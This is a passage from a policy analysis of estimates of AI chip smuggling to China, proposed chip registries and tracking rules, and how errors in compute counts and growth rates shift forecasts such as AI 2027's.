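Epoch AI's median for this method is lower, at 530,000, because it also discounts individual cases.

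The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, which gives a median of 700,000. The two methods' medians are fairly close, but both intervals are wide, and the same smuggling cases may influence both estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
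|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and Epoch AI took its 2024 ranges for sellers and sales from the same source. CNAS itself had little evidence. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024, based partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

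Comparing two records of the same shipments can reveal more than a world total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap is more than five times the recorded exports, so a 10 percent error in either figure wouldn't explain it. Differences in how countries record an import's origin could explain part of it.

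### What serial numbers and mandatory reports would add

A registry would replace the estimated gap with a list of specific chips whose locations nobody could confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system in which owners register each chip and its location with a central regulator, and every sale updates the record. Data centers drawing more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, might also have to register. The paper rates both registries as highly feasible within a year.

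*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that manufacturers enter each chip's serial number in an international database. Customs officers would check shipments against it and seize undeclared chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry, which would keep a record of each chip from manufacture to destruction, to the accounting of nuclear material. It considers registries possible in the near term and says trade data can already be analyzed.

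The Megaspeed case shows why records for individual owners help. The 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia didn't find equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents, half a percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That is too few to notice in a world total, but it was more than a third of Megaspeed's reported imports. With serial numbers, inspectors could also recognize the missing chips if they turned up elsewhere.

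However, serial numbers don't prove where a chip is. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection. A registry therefore needs physical inspections or a way for the chip to confirm its own location. The Chip Security Act, also attached to the defense bill, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

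Nvidia and other companies objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible, according to Eastland. But in late 2026, Nvidia announced that some cloud customers outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, which can provide locations for government audits. This weakens the objection for chips in cooperative data centers, but it doesn't show that tracking would work if an owner disconnected or tampered with the chips.

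The cost of verification depends on how much the regulator wants to check. Recording a serial number is cheap, but inspecting every site above 1 megawatt could mean visiting thousands of data centers. A higher threshold would reduce the cost but make it easier to avoid inspection by dividing a large cluster among small sites. Inspectors could also check a random sample. If 1 percent of registered chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, provided the owners couldn't move chips between inspections.

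Secrecy is harder to resolve because a registry would show which companies were expanding and where their most valuable equipment was, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would want that information. Companies could instead report quarterly production by chip model to a regulator, which would publish only the industry total. This would remove most of the error in the count of chips worldwide and reveal less about customers, but it couldn't be used to locate a hidden cluster.

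Some reporting is already mandatory. Applicants under the H200 rule must disclose their US shipments to BIS. The November rule requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with US headquarters if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government also needs suppliers to identify their customers, because it can't otherwise know how China is using computing power.

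### Converting a count error into time

For forecasting, the error in a count matters less because computing power is growing so fast. Suppose the true amount is *C* and an analyst overestimates it by a factor of *r*. The true amount will reach the analyst's figure after *t* years, when growth has made up the difference:

*C × g^t = r × C*

*t = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)*

Here *g* is annual growth and ln is the natural logarithm. At growth of 3.3 times a year, an overestimate by a factor of 1.8, as in the first Trainium2 estimate, shifts a date by:

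ln(1.8) ÷ ln(3.3) = 0.588 ÷ 1.194 ≈ 0.49 years

| Overestimate | Growth of 3.3 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.8 | 5.9 months | 7.7 months |
| 15 percent | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5 percent | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

The Trainium2 correction changed the world total by only about 5 percent, so it shifted world forecasts by two or three weeks.

An error in the growth rate is worse than one in the starting count because it compounds. If an analyst assumes growth of 3.3 times a year and the true rate is 2.5, the forecast is 32 percent too high after one year, 74 percent too high after two and about four times the true value after five. This error exceeds a 15 percent error in the starting count after about six months, and an error of a factor of 1.8 after a little over two years.

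| Growth needed | At 3.3 times a year | At 2.5 times a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 7 months |
| 100 times | 3.9 years | 5.0 years | 14 months |

A count error would shift both dates by the same amount, but the growth error delays the second date twice as much as the first. These are also the two growth rates that Epoch AI published in 2026. The newer one, for the period since 2024, falls outside the older one's 90 percent interval, but that interval didn't allow for a change in the trend. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but this slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin.

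### Two forecasts and what followed

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, has compute growing from about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. That requires compute to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones.

The table compares this path with the sales estimates from the previous section. The March 2025 figure assumes that a little under half of sales in the first half of 2025 came in the first quarter.

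| End of | *AI 2027* forecast | Estimate from chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | 9 million |
| December 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| September 2026 | 34 million | 42 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's starting point was slightly high and his growth rate too low, so the errors partly canceled out in 2025. By September 2026 the forecast was about 20 percent too low, or roughly three months behind. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the world will reach 100 million in August 2027, about four months earlier than Dean forecast. If they only double each year from the end of 2025, it will reach 100 million in early December, almost exactly when he expected.

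Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) used packaging and memory capacity more directly to forecast GPU production growth of 30 to 100 percent a year, based largely on manufacturers' expansion plans. That growth would make about 100 million H100-equivalents available for a single training run by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

CoWoS capacity has since grown near the top of that range. The midpoints of the year-end estimates from Epoch AI and TrendForce imply that TSMC's capacity grew by 87 percent in 2025 and 93 percent in 2026. The number of accelerators probably grew more slowly, since a wafer holds about half as many Blackwells as Hoppers.

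The study's range for 2030 runs from 20 million to 400 million. At growth of 2.5 times a year, the formula converts this twentyfold difference into a little over three years of growth. The range is useful for deciding whether power plants and chip factories could limit AI training in the early 2030s, but too imprecise for choosing the year a regulation should take effect.

### Good enough to act on, or falsely precise

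Supporters of these estimates argue that governments must make decisions about chips even when companies disclose little. Epoch AI considers its data the most complete public picture of the world's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk describes its estimate as a tool for policymakers if the government has nothing better. Epoch AI's count for Nvidia, one of the best-documented estimates, was within 2 percent of Huang's in packages and 7 percent in computing power. That is accurate enough to establish that the United States has several times as much computing power as China.

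Critics can object that the weaker estimates look too precise. Epoch AI's January 2026 data list 100,000 Ascend 910Bs for the first quarter of 2024, a round number not based on a revenue model, but convert them to 35,378.75 H100-equivalents. A note in the same row says not to take the intervals "too literally", but someone who copies the number into a briefing may leave out the note. In the Trainium2 rows, Epoch AI is relatively confident that Amazon had received more than 2 million chips, but Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million eight days after those rows were last edited.

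A wide range of estimates can still support a decision if the decision would be the same at both ends. For smuggling, 290,000 H100-equivalents would be about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and 1.6 million would be more than half. Either amount could justify stronger enforcement, so the uncertainty needn't delay it. Estimates of Huawei's output are harder to use in deciding whether to sell H200s to China, because the case for withholding them is weaker if Huawei makes 812,000 Ascends a year than if it makes 200,000. The choice of figure is therefore the most important assumption in an official's argument.
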